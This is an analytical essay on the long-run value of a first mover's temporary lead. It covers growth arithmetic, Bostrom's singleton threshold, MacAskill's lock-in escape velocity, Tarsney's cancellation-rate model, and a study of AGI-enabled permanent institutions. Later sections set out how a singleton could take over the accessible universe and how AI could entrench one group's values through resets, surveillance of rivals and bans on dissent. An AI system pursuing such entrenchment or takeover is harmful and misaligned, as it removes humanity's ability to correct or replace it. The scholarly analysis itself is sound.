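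If world output doubles every year, the actor controls only about 25.04% of the 15-year total. If the first year's output is one unit, the world produces 31 units in the first five years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and 32,736 in the next ten. The actor's extra 45 percentage points apply only to the first 31 units, which are less than a thousandth of the total.

| World output doubles every | Actor's share of the fifteen-year total |
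|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
| 20 years | 37.5% |
| 5 years | 31.4% |
| 2 years | 26.2% |
| 1 year | 25.04% |

The timing of the lead matters as much as its length. If output doubles every year, an actor that had its 70% share in the last five years instead of the first five would control about 69% of the total. Counting another ten years of this growth would bring its share of the total back to 25.04%, because any five-year period is a tiny part of the total ten years later.

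The actor still gets more output from its lead when the world grows quickly. Its extra 45 points give it 2.25 units over five years if output is constant, and about 14 units if output doubles every year. Those 14 units are a small part of the total only because the world becomes so rich that, by the fifteenth year, it produces that much in less than eight hours.

### When the total misleads

People usually gain less from extra consumption when they are already rich, which adding up output ignores. If each doubling of a country's consumption is worth the same, consuming 70% of world output instead of 25% is worth about one and a half doublings in each of the five years. This gain is the same however large the world economy becomes later, so growth does not make the early years less important.

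The total is also a poor measure of how the people alive at the time fare. Someone who dies in the fifth year has lived the whole period in a country with 70% of world output, and gets nothing from the enormous output of the next ten years.

Survival can be worth more than either amount. If, without the lead, a rival would have conquered the country in the fifth year, the lead is also worth the country's 25% share of everything the world produces afterwards.

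Finally, the sum assumes the actor used up its extra output or lost it. If it had invested one unit in the fifth year and earned the world's growth rate, it would have had about 1,000 units by the fifteenth. In a fast-growing world, an actor that consumes its surplus early therefore gives up much more output later. An actor that invested its surplus and kept the proceeds would still have a larger share, like the countries that kept land they had claimed while ahead.

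### Influence without possession

An actor can also use a short period of control to change what others do later. In the example with yearly doubling, suppose the actor changes how the world uses 1% of its output over the following ten years. This affects about 327 units of output, more than 20 times the actor's own surplus, even though the actor owns none of them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how little ability an actor would need to shape the far future if nobody opposed it, and calls this minimum the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". *Superintelligence 8*, another part of Katja Grace's reading guide, explains that a set of abilities is above the threshold if a wise singleton with them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is an actor with no opponents, and "wise" means patient and alert to dangers that could end civilisation.

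The threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence would be enough, and so would some combinations of strong abilities in only a few areas, because a patient singleton could use them to develop the rest. One reader of the guide objected that people 20,000 years ago had far less power than people today, and that the difference came from accumulated knowledge rather than intelligence. Another replied that Stone Age people had still spread all over the planet, unlike chimpanzees.

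If Bostrom is right, a singleton's starting resources hardly matter once they are above the threshold. The harder condition to meet is having no opponents. A country with 70% of world output does not meet it if it has nuclear-armed rivals, but a cautious world government with today's technology might. A first mover that expected to lose its lead could therefore affect the far future by helping to found such a government, even if it later had little power within it.

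### Which effects last

The effects of most decisions fade, and some philosophers think the same is true of almost everything people could do now, except cause or prevent human extinction. William MacAskill argues against this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events whose effects could easily have been different, would last for a meaningful part of civilisation's future, and would predictably make that future better or worse.

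MacAskill thinks AGI could bring several such events within decades. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Rulers might live forever, or choose the values of the people and AI systems that came after them. Upheavals would also become rarer. Once people had invented everything they could, no new technology would upset the existing order, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles somewhere.

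Some of these mechanisms work only while somebody stays in power. An immortal dictator who loses a war, for example, has no special influence afterwards. But a company that designs AI minds could keep some influence after losing its lead. If rivals caught up by copying its systems, the copies might keep the values the company had given them, and so spread its influence unless the rivals retrained them.

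MacAskill uses the founders of the United States as his example of people whose values may long outlast them. Their liberal ideas have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States were first to build superintelligence and those ideas shaped the institutions that followed, the founders would have influenced the far future without having held a large share of the world. Their country still had less than 2% of world output in 1820. But they could not choose which of their decisions would last. Their constitution protected slavery, for example, which the country abolished less than 80 years later.

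Leaders can also use a short period of control to secure a longer one. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose each stage has a 10% chance of failing. The leaders then have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. Their risk of losing power is about 1% a year in the first stage, and if it stayed at that level, they would have essentially no chance of lasting 10,000 years. Lasting control therefore requires the yearly risk to keep falling, though no stage has to be perfectly secure.

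### A constant yearly risk

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, examines the view that we should choose what to do mainly by its possible effects on the far future. Tarsney supposes that somebody puts the world into a better state. A later outside event may destroy that state, or it may be one that would have brought about the same state if the person had not acted. After either event, what the person did no longer matters. Tarsney assumes that the risk of such events stays constant.

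If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt), and its expected duration is 1/r years. The difference lasts 100 years on average at a rate of 1% a year, and 10,000 years at 0.01%.

| Rate of cancelling events | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Years until 99% of its expected value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
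| 1% a year | 100 years | 0.005% | 461 |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 90% | 46,052 |

The last column assumes the difference is worth the same amount every year it lasts, as in Tarsney's version where humanity stays on Earth. In his other version, people begin settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they have reached grows roughly with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts longer also affects far more people. Once other stars provide most of the value, a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth about 10,000 times as much.

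Tarsney uses both versions to compare spending $1 million on health programmes in poor countries with spending it to slightly reduce the chance that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Under cautious assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction does more good only if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years if people settle the stars, or once in 83 million years if they stay on Earth. Under more generous assumptions about how much risk the money could remove and how much value Earth could support, once in about 170 years would be rare enough even if people stay on Earth.

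A first mover's political achievements would probably be less lasting than preventing extinction. Tarsney suggests that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo, and that others are more likely to bring them about later anyway. Even preventing extinction may make less difference than it seems. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. He estimates that if these replacements would be as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less.

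Nobody knows the rate of cancelling events, and this uncertainty raises the expected duration. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected duration is 199 years, and the unlikely lower rate accounts for about half of it. Tarsney finds that small chances of very low rates, together with small chances of enormous future populations, are enough to make the far future decisive for someone who simply maximises expected value. But he worries about basing decisions on such unlikely outcomes.

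### Could an institution last for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives reasons to think the rate could become extremely low. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its values. Written laws are often unclear about situations their authors did not foresee, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that understood what its founders wanted and ask it about new cases. It could protect the stored mind from damage by keeping several copies. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

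The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. AI systems would do all its essential work, so it would not depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides. Since these systems might change their goals as they learned, the institution could test them, reset them often and run fresh copies of the original mind for important decisions. As a last resort, it could forbid any research or discussion that might change its values.

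Lastly, it would have to survive disasters and enemies. It could store copies of everything it needed across the Earth, and eventually in other solar systems. If it were much stronger than everyone else, it could watch for anyone trying to build a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt it.

Past governments have been far less stable. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that AGI could remove all of these causes. Removing only one might achieve little. They cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

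They are most confident about preserving information and resisting enemies, and less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals. Nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems goals reliably, and there may be sources of drift nobody has thought of. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Even a 90% chance of lasting a million years would imply a yearly risk of about one in 10 million, a thousandth of the lower rate in the table above.

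Their claim is only that this is possible, and it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, at least at first. A first mover with 70% of world output might need other powers' agreement to create one. But the founders would not have to stay in charge, because the institution could enforce rules that gave them no special position. A first mover that expected to decline might want the institution to protect voting rights or ban conquest, since such rules would help the country once it was weaker.

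### Does only lasting control matter?

Someone who cares mainly about the long run could reasonably conclude that only lasting control matters. The future could be vast. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the accessible universe could support the equivalent of at least 10^58 human lives run on computers. Whoever has power later will decide how to use those resources, and can repeal laws, abandon customs and retrain AI systems that an earlier leader left behind. An actor that had a 70% share of the world for five years and 25% from then on would then be in almost the same position as one that always had 25%.

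The opposite view is that temporary gains matter in themselves. Five years of better food, medicine and safety are good for the people who have them, even if many more people live later. Such gains are also easier to predict. Tarsney uses for comparison a health programme that saves about 333 lives per $1 million. By contrast, he cites research in which experts' political forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, though still better than chance.

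On both views, a first mover can lose control and still have a lasting effect. Suppose it uses its five years with a 70% share to improve how 1% of the world's output is used, and the improvement lasts until some event cancels it. The table shows how much output the improvement is expected to affect, as a multiple of the extra output the first mover controlled during its lead.

| World output | Change cancelled at 1% a year | Change cancelled at 0.01% a year |
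|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 times | 44 times |
| Doubles yearly until year 15, then constant | about 1,100 times | about 117,000 times |

If the world economy does not grow, the lasting change affects more output than the lead did only if it is expected to last more than 225 years. With fast growth, even a change that lasts a century on average affects far more output than the lead did, because most of that century comes after the world has become thousands of times richer. Someone who thinks only lasting control matters must therefore believe that later powers would cancel almost any change within months or a few years of the first mover losing its lead.

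How much growth matters depends on what makes output valuable. If output mainly makes the same number of people richer, and each doubling of their income is worth the same, growth hardly affects the comparison. If it supports more people and every life counts equally, as Tarsney assumes, growth matters a great deal. Someone who gives special weight to people already alive could prefer the five good years in every case in the table.

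The answer also depends on whose gain we are counting. If world output is constant, the first mover's extra output during its lead would otherwise have gone to others. That is a gain for the first mover's citizens, even if they later lose it. For someone who cares equally about everyone, it is a gain only if the first mover uses the output better than the others would have.
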